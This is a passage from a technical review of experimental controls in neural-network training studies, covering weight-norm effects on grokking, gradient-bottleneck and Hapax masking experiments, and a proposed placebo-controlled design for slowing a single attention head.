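Gibson and colleagues did not slow an unrelated component. However, the threshold depends on which circuit is faster, so it is partly protected against general harm. If an intervention slowed both circuits by the same factor, the same circuit would still win at every K and the threshold would not change, so a uniform slowdown can't explain the doubling. The check with plain SGD supports this, since the intervention delayed the induction head but did not affect memorising. Memorising serves as a comparison, much as the memory-based strategy did for Singh and colleagues.

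Supplying the chain's identity rules out more explanations, because it doesn't restrict the network and so can't have raised the threshold by reducing capacity or learning speed. But it may change more than the speed of memorising. A network that knows the chain can make the best possible prediction from the first state onwards, so memorising also becomes a better solution, which could account for part of the tenfold rise.

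Uneven harm to the two circuits could still explain the doubling. The first memorising strategy to appear needs the first layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence, which an untrained network already does approximately. An induction head needs both attention layers to change. Slowing almost any learning in the attention layers might therefore hinder the induction head more than the memorising strategy and raise the threshold. The experiment is good evidence that relative speed determines which circuit wins, but weaker evidence that previous-state attention has a special role.

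A close placebo would apply the same formula, with the same w, to attention two positions back. It would act on the same matrices and might reproduce much of the unwanted push on attention. If the threshold stayed near 94, the doubling would be due to previous-state attention in particular. For the other experiment, the researcher could supply a randomly chosen identity for each sequence, which adds the same number of weights but no information.

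Both interventions raised the threshold, but so would anything that makes induction heads less likely to form. Lowering the threshold would be stronger evidence. For example, if slowing the memorising circuit made the head form at K = 60, where it otherwise never appears, general harm could hardly explain the result. Slowing only that circuit is difficult, because Gibson and colleagues traced both circuits through both feed-forward blocks. Changing the data is easier. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), transformers learned Markov chains much faster when the frequencies of single states carried no useful information. With no simpler solution to learn first, they formed the induction head sooner.

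## Controlling for weight norm in studies of grokking

An intervention can change when a network groks just by changing the norm (overall size) of its weights. Adding a second loss or changing the weight decay alters the norm. Freezing one component may alter it too, because the frozen weights neither grow nor decay, and the other weights may grow to compensate. A delay caused this way is general harm, since it does not depend on what the frozen component does.

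### How the norm affects timing

In a typical grokking run, the weight norm rises while the network memorises its training data and then falls under weight decay. Kataria tracked the norm in 14 runs that generalised long after memorising, and in all of them it had fallen by the time they generalised. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a run would grok. Runs whose norm fell faster did grok sooner, but this is only a correlation.

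Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested for a causal effect in June by rescaling all the weights after every step, which kept the norm at a chosen value. They first measured the norm at which untouched networks grokked, here called the natural norm, and then held the norm at multiples of it. These are the medians over 16 seeds for a small network without attention, trained on addition modulo 59:

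| Held norm (multiple of the natural norm) | Median transition time (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The transition time grew exponentially with the norm up to about 1.25 times the natural norm, and a 10% larger norm roughly doubled it. In a one-layer transformer, the exponent was twice as large, so the same 10% increase multiplied the time by nearly five. The second row is close to a sham intervention because it applies the same rescaling at the natural norm. The network still groks at about its usual time, so the rescaling itself does not cause the delays.

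A curve this steep is easy to mistake for a threshold. At 1.3 times the natural norm, no seed grokked before step 20,000, which Truong and colleagues had earlier interpreted as prevention. In the transformer, runs held 15% above the natural norm seemed stuck at step 30,000 but grokked at a median of about 74,000 steps.

The norm seems to act mainly through the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Larger weights produce larger logits, which make the network so confident about its training examples that the gradient almost vanishes. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) divided the logits by a fixed number, which shrinks them without changing the norm. With the norm held 15% above its natural value, shrinking the logits to their ordinary size removed 83% of the extra delay in grokking for addition modulo 59 and 89% for addition modulo 97,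 with an uncertainty of about two percentage points. It barely changed the time to memorise the training examples.

A larger norm also makes each Adam step turn the weights through a smaller angle, because the step's length is about the same whatever the norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the norm. The effective learning rate probably matters most in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so largely cancels the norm's effect on the logits.

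### A training signal with true or false structure

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, had to control for the norm because the intervention more than doubled it. The July study asked whether grokking comes late because the network needs time to form the right internal structure. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 97, and left out layer normalisation so that the norm would keep its effect. Every step used all the training examples, so an epoch here is one step. The loss had an extra term:

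total loss = prediction loss + s · grouping loss

The grouping loss falls when examples in the same group have similar hidden representations and examples in different groups have dissimilar ones. The strength s was 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Only the choice of groups differed between conditions:

- The true grouping puts together pairs with the same a + b modulo 97.
- The sibling grouping uses a − b instead, which is a real pattern but the wrong one for addition.
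- The random grouping has groups of the same sizes as the true one, but no pattern.

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), a companion study, added a grouping by bands. It puts (23, 41) and (28, 45) together because 23 and 28 fall in the same block of ten, as do 41 and 45.

| Training | Grokked within 50,000 epochs | Median transition time | Median ratio to the same seed's ordinary run |
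|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 1 |
| True grouping, s = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 1.17 |
| True grouping, s = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 1.22 |
| True grouping, s = 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 0.80 |
| Sibling grouping, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 1.25 |
| Bands, all strengths | 1 of 15 | Over 50,000 | – |
| Random grouping, all strengths | 0 of 20 | Over 50,000 | At least 2.2 |
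| Ordinary, with replayed norm | 0 of 15 | Over 50,000 | At least 2.2 |

The difference between 22 of 30 runs with the true grouping and 0 of 20 with the random one would arise by chance about once in eight million experiments, although that calculation counts the same seeds several times. The sibling grouping did at least as well as the true one. According to Howe, a network can build both from sines and cosines of the two numbers, whereas bands need different features and random groups can only be memorised. The results are therefore evidence that the grouping must involve the right features, but not that it must be the true one.

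The evidence that the true grouping speeds up grokking is much weaker. At s = 1, one seed grokked at epoch 2,000 instead of 5,500, but two seeds did not grok at all. Six of the ten seeds grokked earlier than in their ordinary runs, but at least six would do so 38% of the time if the grouping loss had no effect on speed.

### Replaying the norm

The true grouping raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To test whether this mattered, Howe recorded the norm at every epoch of these runs, then trained 15 ordinary networks from the same starting weights on the same data, rescaling their weights after each step to match the recorded norm. None of the 15 grokked, even with the norm history of a run that had grokked in half the usual time. The change in norm does severe harm by itself, so it cannot explain why some runs with the true grouping grokked early.

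The replay does not show how much harm the norm did in the original runs, because it did not reproduce their logits. With the grouping loss, the networks assigned their answers a probability of 60–70%. In the replay, the logits grew to around 10,000 and the probability passed 99%. If the norm acts mostly through the logits, the replay applied a much stronger dose than the original runs received. Matching the total norm also does not control how the norm is divided among the layers. When Truong kept the total fixed but changed how it was split between the embedding and the output layer, the transition time varied by a factor of up to 2.2.

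The dose was also far too strong to measure a delay. In the companion study, ordinary training slowed about 31-fold for every 10 units of norm above the best value, 45, and never grokked at 20 units above it. The replayed norm went at least 60 units above it. Smaller increases would have produced transition times that Howe could compare. The experiment also lacks a sham arm that replays an ordinary run's norm onto an identical run, which should change nothing.

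The weight norm does not explain why the random grouping failed, since the sibling grouping raised the norm to a peak of about 120 and 14 of 15 runs still grokked.

Howe also replayed the norm in the opposite direction, which was more informative. The network trained with the true grouping at s = 1, but its norm followed that of the same seed's ordinary run. All ten seeds grokked, a median of 6.6 times sooner than in the ordinary runs. Both arms had the same norm at every epoch, so the norm cannot account for the difference. However, the grouping loss keeps the logits small even when the groups are random, and small logits alone can speed up grokking. In Truong's experiment, small logits cut the transition time from 12,600 steps to 3,450 at a fixed norm. Replaying the ordinary norm onto runs with sibling or random groups would separate the effect of small logits from that of the true grouping,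 but Howe used only the true grouping.

Runs with the true grouping and the weight norm held at 45 grokked 8.6 times sooner than ordinary runs. When the companion study held ordinary runs at the best norm, they grokked just as fast, so Howe attributes the speed at that norm to the norm itself. The grouping mattered at larger norms, where 10 extra units slowed training only 1.22-fold with the grouping, compared with 31-fold without it. Both slowdown estimates come from three seeds at each norm.

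### Holding the norm fixed and switching off weight decay

In a May 2026 experiment, Truong, Truong and colleagues tested whether grokking requires the weight norm to fall (*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and intervened as soon as it had memorised its training data. They ran three seeds in each arm.

| Arm | Norm after memorisation | Grokked within 30,000 steps |
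|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fell from about 109 to 48 at the transition | 3 of 3, at about 2,000–4,000 steps |
| All weights multiplied by 0.9 once | Dropped by 10%, then evolved freely | 3 of 3, at about the usual time |
| Norm held fixed | Stayed at about 109 | 0 of 3 |
| Weight decay switched off | Grew | 0 of 3 |

(Truong and colleagues describe the sudden drop as 19%, which refers to the squared norm.)

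The paper concludes that grokking requires weight decay to shrink the norm. Three seeds are enough to establish a large delay, because the failed runs lasted at least 26,000 steps longer than the baseline needed to grok, while transition times normally vary by about 20%. But three failures are weak evidence that such networks never grok. If 60% of such networks grokked within 30,000 steps, all three runs would still fail 6% of the time.

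More seeds would not solve the problem of the dose. The third arm held the norm at 2.3 times its value at the baseline's transition, and in the June experiments only 1.3 times delayed the median transition to almost 28,000 steps. The networks differ, so the June curve does not predict the delay here, but a run of 30,000 steps could easily miss a late transition. It could also miss one in the arm without weight decay, because grokking can take longer without decay. For that reason, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) allowed runs without decay up to 4,000,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for runs with it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with Adam but no decay had not generalised after 15,000 epochs, but they might have done so with longer training.

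Truong ran a gentler version with 12 seeds for each of two moduli, using the network without attention. After 800 steps of normal training, one copy continued freely and another kept its norm fixed at that point, when it would otherwise have fallen. All the copies grokked, but fixing the norm lengthened the remaining time from 4,225 steps to 7,200 for addition modulo 59, and from 1,950 to 6,600 for modulo 97.

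Lyle and colleagues found that transformers without layer normalisation grokked quickly and consistently when periodic rescaling kept the weight norm near its starting value. With layer normalisation, the same rescaling stopped them from generalising unless weight decay could shrink the normalisation layers' scale parameters. The May network had layer normalisation, so its failures may be specific to networks with layer normalisation.

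The two failed arms are also less independent than they look. With AdamW, each step changes the weights w to

(1 − ηλ) · w − η · u

where u is Adam's update before the learning rate is applied. Rescaling the result to a fixed norm keeps only its direction, which is the same as the direction of

w − η/(1 − ηλ) · u

At the settings used here, the fixed-norm arm trains exactly as if weight decay were off and the learning rate were 0.1% higher. The two arms differ only in whether the norm can grow, so counting them together as six failures gives one intervention nearly double weight.

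The sudden drop in norm changed the transition time by a median of +80 steps, with an interval from −353 to +419. This says little about the theory, which predicts only a small speed-up. According to the study's formula, the time from memorising to grokking is about

ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

where V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation, V* is its value at the transition, and κ is a measured constant of about 0.25. Cutting V_mem by 19% should save about 420 steps, or 13% of the wait, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds could rule out only changes of about 30% or more. The June experiments are better evidence. Single rescalings of up to 30% in either direction moved the transition by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Timing seems to depend on the norm over a long stretch of training.

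A graded version of the May experiment would halve or quarter weight decay after memorisation instead of removing it. The formula predicts that the wait would double or quadruple, to roughly 6,000 or 12,000 steps, which is short enough to observe in a 30,000-step run.

### Checking the norm when freezing one component

A sustained 10% rise in the norm of the unfrozen weights could double the transition time in a network like the one in the June experiments, even if the frozen component had no role in the circuit. A researcher who freezes a head should therefore record the norm of all the other weights, layer by layer, and the size of their updates, and compare both with the values for the same weights in the untouched run. The total norm is a poor substitute because it includes the frozen head. It also helps to record the size of the logits, which can differ greatly between two runs with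 equal norms.

If the norms differ between the frozen and untouched runs, the researcher can add a replay arm that leaves the head unfrozen and makes the other weights follow the norms from the frozen run. A delay as long as the one in the frozen run would mean the norm is enough to explain it. The opposite arm keeps the head frozen and gives the other weights their norms from the untouched run. Any delay that remains needs another explanation. If the updates have changed size relative to the weights, a similar arm can rescale the updates to match.

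A single change in norm is not an adequate placebo for a lasting intervention. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, reset two of eight attention heads during training and, as a control, clipped the norm once at the same moment. Resetting the heads made their attention patterns differ less later, while clipping had no significant effect. Verma concludes that the heads' structure matters rather than the size of the weights. But the difference between the two interventions was significant at only one of the two weight decay strengths, and not when Verma pooled them. The network also had layer normalisation, so a single clip would probably have had little effect anyway.

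The norm can be a result of the circuit's timing as well as a cause, which also complicates replay. If the norm falls faster once the circuit has formed, a frozen run will have a higher norm because its circuit is late. Replaying that norm would then carry over part of the effect under study, as matching on the loss does. The safest comparison uses the period before the circuit starts to form in the untouched run, when the delay cannot yet have caused a difference in norm.

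## Withholding part of the training signal

Freezing a component and controlling the weight norm both act directly on the weights. A researcher can instead leave every weight free to change and withhold some of the gradient or some of the training text. This can still cause general harm, because a network with less feedback may learn everything more slowly. Two recent studies included controls for that harm. One restricted the gradient without restricting the network's computation, and the other removed an equal amount of text at random.

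### Restricting only the gradient

The last part of a language model, its language-model head, multiplies the final list of numbers h at each position by a matrix W, which gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In training, the gradient g for the logits returns to the layers below through the same matrix, transposed:

logits = W · h

gradient for h = Wᵀ · g

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. The rank of W cannot exceed the width of h, and vocabularies are usually much larger than that, so most of g never reaches the layers below. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this in five families of language models and found 95–99% of the gradient's length in directions that do not get through. (Perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the part that does get through has 14–31% of the original length,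 not 1–5%.)

To find out whether this slows training, Godey and Artzi trained eight networks of about 2 billion weights that differed only in the rank of the head, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 network needed about a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss of the rank-32 network. But a low-rank head also limits which combinations of logits the network can produce, so the slowdown could come from lost capacity.

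Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two explanations in a much smaller network, with four layers and a width of 32, that predicts text one byte at a time. In the forward arm, a low-rank head replaced the normal one, which restricted both the logits and the returning gradient. In the backward-only arm, the normal head computed the logits and received its normal update, but the gradient returned through the best low-rank approximation of W. Murugan rescaled this gradient to its normal size and chose a learning rate for each arm separately. The table shows the increase in validation loss over ordinary training, which reached 2.253 after 600 steps, averaged over five seeds:

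| Rank | Backward only | Forward and backward | Paired difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.081 (0.030 to 0.131) |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 | 0.103 (0.054 to 0.152) |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 | 0.091 (0.057 to 0.126) |

Full rank in this network is 32, so the backward-only procedure at rank 32 is a sham intervention. It reproduced ordinary training exactly, which means the added code does not cause the losses in the second column.

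### What the paired difference measures

If the two kinds of harm simply add up, then

forward arm's increase = cost of lost capacity + cost of restricted gradient

The backward-only arm measures the harm from withholding part of the training signal. Subtracting its loss from the forward arm's, seed by seed, leaves the harm from reduced capacity. Reduced capacity accounts for a little over half of the forward arm's total harm at ranks 16 and 8, and just under a third at rank 4.

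The subtraction assumes that restricting the gradient harms a low-rank network as much as a full-rank one, which may overestimate the harm. Some directions in h don't affect the output of a low-rank head, so the layers below need no feedback about them, and the gradient those layers receive is correct for their network. In the backward-only arm, those directions still affect the logits, but the layers below get no feedback about them. If the restriction harms the low-rank network less, the subtraction removes too much. If it does no harm to that network, the head itself accounts for the full increase of 0.144 at rank 16. The capacity part would therefore lie between 0.081 and 0.144.

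Reducing "capacity" also changes several things at once. The normal head has 256 × 32 = 8,192 weights, while the rank-16 head has 4,608 and the rank-4 head 1,152. The low-rank head is also a product of two trainable matrices, and as in the two-weight model, each factor may learn slowly while the other is small, which could matter in a run of only 600 steps. A rank-4 head can express much less than a rank-16 head, yet the paired difference is almost the same for both, so part of that difference may come from the product form. The forward arm lacks a sham for this, which would be a rank-32 head built as a product of two matrices.

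The pattern was similar in a second network with 2.26 million weights, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Halving the rank of the gradient raised the loss by 0.059, and halving the rank of the head raised it by 0.180. The first figure is less certain, because its interval runs from just below zero to 0.111 when the seed that Murugan used to choose learning rates is excluded. Even without that seed, the difference between the arms stays clearly above zero.

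These results show that a low-rank head does harm beyond what the restricted gradient can explain, at least in small networks. They do not settle whether ordinary heads hold training back, because the backward-only arm removes gradient directions that normally reach the layers below, while Godey and Artzi are concerned with directions that never reach them. Godey and Artzi's networks were also nearly a thousand times larger.

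The part of the gradient that never reaches the layers below still trains the head. When Murugan removed it from the head's update, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any arm in the table, though this result comes from only three seeds. A researcher who withholds a signal from one part of a network therefore has to check whether other parts still use it.

### Removing the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model needs induction heads to develop other kinds of in-context learning. Their training method, Hapax, leaves a position out of the loss if its token and the one before it have already appeared together in the same context. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" twice, the loss excludes the second "Lovelace" because an induction head could have copied it. The token stays in the input, and all the network's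 weights remain trainable.

Hapax removed 31.7% of the positions from the loss. For a placebo, Şahin and colleagues removed the same share at random. They compared the three kinds of training at step 5,000:

| Training | Share of positions removed | Validation loss | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| Random mask | 31.7% | 2.70 | 93.5% |
| Hapax | 31.7% | 3.76 | 13.3% |

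Losing almost a third of the feedback therefore makes little difference in itself. The Hapax network's failure to copy must depend on which positions lost feedback.

The rise in loss probably comes from the copyable positions too. Şahin and colleagues measured losses at positions that copying cannot predict and found them slightly lower with Hapax than with normal training. If the validation losses in the table average over every position, the extra 1.09 nats must come from the other 31.7% of positions, at about 3.4 nats each. At those positions, the Hapax network typically gives the correct token about a thirtieth of the probability that a normal network gives it.

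Hapax also produced fewer induction heads than normal training, with 1 among 128 heads compared with 12. In two further seeds, the normal networks had 8 and 9 heads that put over 80% of their attention where an induction head should, while the Hapax networks had 1 and 2. Some heads in the Hapax networks still showed a weaker form of this pattern, but of the ten that showed it most strongly in the main run, six made the copied token less likely.

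### What the random mask does not match

The random mask was a weak placebo because it barely harmed training. Each training step averages the gradient over about 2 million tokens, and dropping 31.7% of them at random still leaves nearly 1.4 million that are typical of the text. If tokens were independent, this would make the gradient only about 21% noisier. Like the mask, the random subspaces in the grokking experiments matched the real intervention in size but hardly disturbed training.

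The two masks also remove different kinds of text. Hapax removes second and later occurrences of common pairs such as "of the", endings of words that the tokenizer splits, and repeated names. A network that can copy predicts these tokens easily. The random mask removes easy and hard tokens in their usual proportions, so the Hapax network trains on harder text with fewer common phrases.

Equal numbers of positions can also carry unequal amounts of information. Murugan showed this by training a small network to learn a fixed partner for each symbol. Every symbol counted 128 times towards the loss in both conditions. The network reached 100% accuracy when those 128 positions came from separately drawn sequences, but only 26.6% when they came from two sequences that each repeated the symbol 64 times. Repetitions in real text are less extreme, but a network probably learns less about names from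 a second "Ada Lovelace" than from a new name. In that respect, Hapax may withhold less information than the random mask does.

The largest mismatch is that Hapax penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears first and "Ada Byron" later. "Byron" stays in the loss because the pair is new, and a network that copies "Lovelace" there gets it wrong. At every position Hapax keeps, the correct token has never followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so copying can only raise the training loss. This would explain why the Hapax network became less likely to repeat natural text during training. The random mask leaves the usual balance between successful and unsuccessful copying, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the lost reward and how much from the penalty.

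A closer placebo would remove the same pairs of tokens from contexts where they had not appeared before. For every second "Ada Lovelace" that Hapax removes, it would remove a first "Ada Lovelace" somewhere else. This would match the kind of token and its difficulty for a network without induction heads, though the most common pairs might not have enough first occurrences to match every repeat removed. Another arm could also leave out positions where copying gives the wrong answer, to separate the effect of rewarding correct copying from that of penalizing incorrect copying. That arm would remove far more text, so it would need its own placebo with an equally large mask.

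### Abilities that need more than copying

Şahin and colleagues tested the networks on tasks with five worked examples. In some tasks, the answer is in the question, as when the network has to pick the first of five words. Accuracy on that task fell from 95.6% with normal training to 17.1% with Hapax. In other tasks, the network has to supply something new, such as the capital of a country. Accuracy on the capitals task rose from 29.6% to 42.3%. Average accuracy over 34 tasks of this second kind was similar, at 20.6% for normal training and 19.5% for Hapax. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant.

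This finding depends less on the placebo than the finding that copying declined, because the average hardly changed and general harm from the missing text would only have made the Hapax network look worse. It mainly requires that the intervention worked, and the copying results show that it largely did. However, the Hapax network could still copy somewhat. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the normal network's at the end of training, so a weaker form of induction may have been enough to support the other tasks.

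The timing also suggests that the two abilities can develop separately. In the two further seeds, the normal networks' gain from context, measured with Olsson and colleagues' comparison of early and late tokens, peaked at step 1,600. The Hapax networks showed almost no gain by then and later did worse with more context. Yet in both kinds of network, accuracy on the tasks that require new answers stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose, so suppressing induction heads caused no obvious delay in this ability. The random-mask run stopped at step 5,000, too early to serve as a placebo for the final scores at around step 20,000.

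The stronger claim that Hapax improves these abilities rests partly on a test that favours Hapax. In the ordinary test, the correct answer sometimes appears among the five examples, which helps a network that copies. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the correct answer left out of the examples. Hapax then did better on 26 of 28 tasks, and its average was 22.1% against 15.1%. But in this version, every answer in the examples is wrong for the question being asked, so a network that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage. If a task has only two possible answers, a network can get it right just by avoiding the one in the examples. Tasks with many possible answers are fairer, and the result for capitals was almost the same in both tests.

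The average also did not fall in a network with 2.8 billion weights, where Hapax scored 25.2% and normal training 23.0% in the ordinary test. A stricter mask, which treated similar tokens as repeats and removed 52.5% of positions, sharply lowered the smaller network's average to 10.9%, although translation into English improved. That drop could come from the amount of text removed or from its kind. Comparison with the random mask cannot show which, because that mask removed only 31.7% of positions.

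### More signal as well as less

Hapax gives copyable positions either full weight in the loss or none. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested four loss weights, with four seeds each, in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They first estimated how each attention head's contribution to the loss responds to each token in the training text. These estimates identified tokens closely tied to the induction circuit, most of them in repeated phrases.

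| Weight of these tokens in the loss | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 | Normal, usually one head and sometimes two |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three heads |

The arms with extra weight are the most useful addition because general harm could hardly explain an earlier transition. The same is true of Olsson and colleagues' change of architecture. A weight of 1 serves as the sham.

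All four weightings act on the same chosen tokens, so the series still needs a placebo that gives random tokens the same weights. Giving extra weight to rare or difficult tokens might also speed up the formation of induction heads. The zero weight also weakened previous-token heads and somewhat changed the network's response to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, which suggests that the network also learned other things from the chosen tokens.

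### Blocking a component while the reward remains

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly, without changing what the network was rewarded for. In one attempt, they penalised the induction-head attention pattern at copyable positions. The pattern weakened, but the network learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. In another, they reset any head in a 160-million-weight network to random values once it began to look like an induction head. The network ended up with three times as many heads showing the pattern as a normally trained one.

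Freezing one head also leaves the reward for copying in place, so other heads may take over in the same way. Hapax removes that reward, but it affects every component that learns from those positions, so we can learn little from it about any particular head.

In a freezing experiment, too, the placebo has to prevent as much learning as the real intervention does. Freezing weights that would barely have changed would be as weak a placebo as the random mask.

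A sham run at zero dose checks only part of the code. Murugan's rank-32 run could not have revealed a mistake in choosing which directions to drop, because at full rank none are dropped. Finding such a mistake requires a second check at a nonzero dose, such as confirming that the returning gradient has rank 16. In a freezing experiment, the equivalent check is that the chosen weights do not change.

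## What the cases share, and a control design for freezing a head

Published experiments have controlled for general harm in different ways, and each has left something out.

| Study | What it restricted or changed | Placebo | Matched on | Doses and seeds | Delay predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | All weights except BatchNorm's | Random weights trained instead | Number of weights | Two random weights per channel, then more | No (measured accuracy) |
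| Singh and colleagues | Seven of eight layer-2 heads | Other choices of seven | Layer and number of heads | One dose, 5 seeds | No |
| Saha and colleagues | One layer, from a chosen moment | None of equal size | – | 20 moments in the main task, 3 seeds | No |
| Billa | One of two blocks, steps 0–1,000 | The other block | Number of weights | One dose, 2 seeds | Direction only |
| Xu | Gradient outside 16 learned directions | 16 random directions | Number of dimensions | 4 doses, 3 seeds per task | No |
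| Gibson and colleagues | Gradient through previous-state attention | None | – | One dose, 4 seeds | Direction only |
| Howe | Added a grouping loss, which raised the norm | Random groups; replayed norm | Group sizes; norm at every step | 3 strengths, 5–10 seeds | Direction only |
| Murugan | Rank of the returning gradient | None, but a full-rank sham | – | 3 ranks, 5 seeds | Direction only (measured loss) |
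| Şahin and colleagues | Loss at copyable positions | Random positions | Number of positions | One main dose, 3 seeds | No |
| Wang and Murfet | Loss weight of tokens tied to induction | None | – | 4 weights, 4 seeds | Direction only |
| Jeong and colleagues | Starting alignment with a computed subspace | Random subspace | Dimensions, norm and concentration | Several alignments, 20 untouched seeds | Yes, by a formula with fitted constants |

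Only Frankle and colleagues, Xu, Howe, and Jeong and colleagues tried a placebo at several doses, and only Jeong and colleagues compared the slopes of the dose-response curves for the target and the placebo. Placebos matched to the target by number often did a different amount of harm. At partial doses, Xu's random directions and Şahin and colleagues' random positions hardly disturbed training. The strongest doses were usually the least informative, because a run that never makes the transition has no transition time to compare. Most of the predictions concerned only the direction of the effect, which general harm can often reproduce.

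Five searches of arXiv, which did not cover blogs or company websites, found no experiment that slows or freezes a target head by degrees and does the same to matched heads. Two experiments come fairly close. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) has both a dose and a placebo, since it compares removing 1 to 300 induction heads with removing the same number of random heads, but it does this only in trained models. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) intervenes during training, but only around the midpoint, usually long after an induction circuit has formed. Its method replaces the attention patterns of selected heads with fixed ones, while their value and output weights keep learning.

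### The network and the arms

The missing experiment would fit on one graphics card. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether induction needs one particular previous-token head in a two-layer network with eight heads per layer. The residual stream is 512 numbers wide, and each layer also has a feed-forward part with 2,048 units. One head has 131,072 weights, or 1/48 of the network's total excluding embeddings.

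The network trains on ordinary text, except that one sequence in ten is a string of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. The ordinary text gives the other heads something to learn, so that slowing them can do harm. The repeated strings keep induction useful, because they are new every time and the network cannot memorise them. According to a theorem in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, which applies to a simplified transformer, memorising common associations shrinks the induction circuit's gradient to the share of the data that memorising cannot solve.

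| Arm | What learns more slowly | Values of m | Runs per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Sham | Nothing, but the code treats the target as if it did | 1 | 1 |
| Target | The previous-token head | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated heads | Four other layer-1 heads, one at a time | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0 | 16 |
| Random weights | 131,072 weights scattered over the other seven layer-1 heads | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0 | 4 |
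| Whole network | Everything | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 3 |

That makes 29 runs per seed, or 348 with twelve seeds. The multiplier scales each update after the optimiser computes it, and the base learning rate stays constant. The multiplier applies to all four of the head's matrices because induction heads formed even with frozen query and key weights in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025).

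Selecting the wrong weights is easy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes such a mistake in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small. The code set a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. The measured effects had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct removal, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

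A freeze can go wrong in the same way. If the output matrix multiplies the heads' combined values from the left, the target's output weights are the 64 columns that read from it. Freezing 64 rows instead would freeze an eighth of every head's output weights. A sham run would not reveal this mistake. A better test is to zero the selected weights in a copy of the network and check that only the target's contribution disappears.

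The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to measure the transition. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that log-probability crossed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. In this design, the researcher could check accuracy on the repeated strings every 20 steps and define the transition time as the first check at which accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for the next two checks. Public checkpoints are often too far apart for this. Baherwani and colleagues had checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for most of training and used the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it.

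### Choosing heads before they have roles

At the start of training, no head is the previous-token head yet, and the researcher cannot predict where it will form from its position in another seed. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), attention to the previous token developed at similar times in different seeds of the Pythia models, but in different places. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, six seeds of a small model learned the same retrieval task, one using mainly first-layer heads and the other five using mainly heads from the last three layers.

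The untouched run therefore has to come first for every seed. At that run's transition, the researcher measures how strongly each layer-1 head attends to the previous token and chooses the strongest as the target. Waiting until the end of training could lead to a different choice of head. In three language models with about a billion active weights, Xu (2026, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*) compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those in the finished model. Only about a third of the heads found at either point were found at both. In one model, the two strongest early heads later lost the induction pattern completely.

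If the intervention starts at step 0, even this choice is only a prediction of which head will take the role. Intervening that early may shift the role to another head, and the researcher would then be slowing a head that no longer matters. Branching from a checkpoint of the untouched run after the role is settled is safer. To find that point, the researcher restarts a few pilot seeds from several checkpoints, five times per checkpoint, with the training data in a new order each time. If the same head takes the role all five times, the role is probably fixed, since with eight interchangeable heads this would happen by chance only once in 4,096 tries. Every branch has to copy the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

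The role may settle only just before the transition, which would leave little time to slow the head. This is a real possibility because Muşat and colleagues proved that the previous-token step forms last in their simplified model. In that case, the researcher could assign the role in advance by giving one head's starting weights a slight tendency to attend to the previous token. Jeong and colleagues did something similar with two subspaces that can both solve their task. Their networks otherwise always settled on the same subspace, but a starting alignment with the other changed the outcome in three of ten runs at 0.15 and in all ten at 0.18. Assigning the role answers a slightly different question, because it shows what happens to a head that was given an initial advantage.

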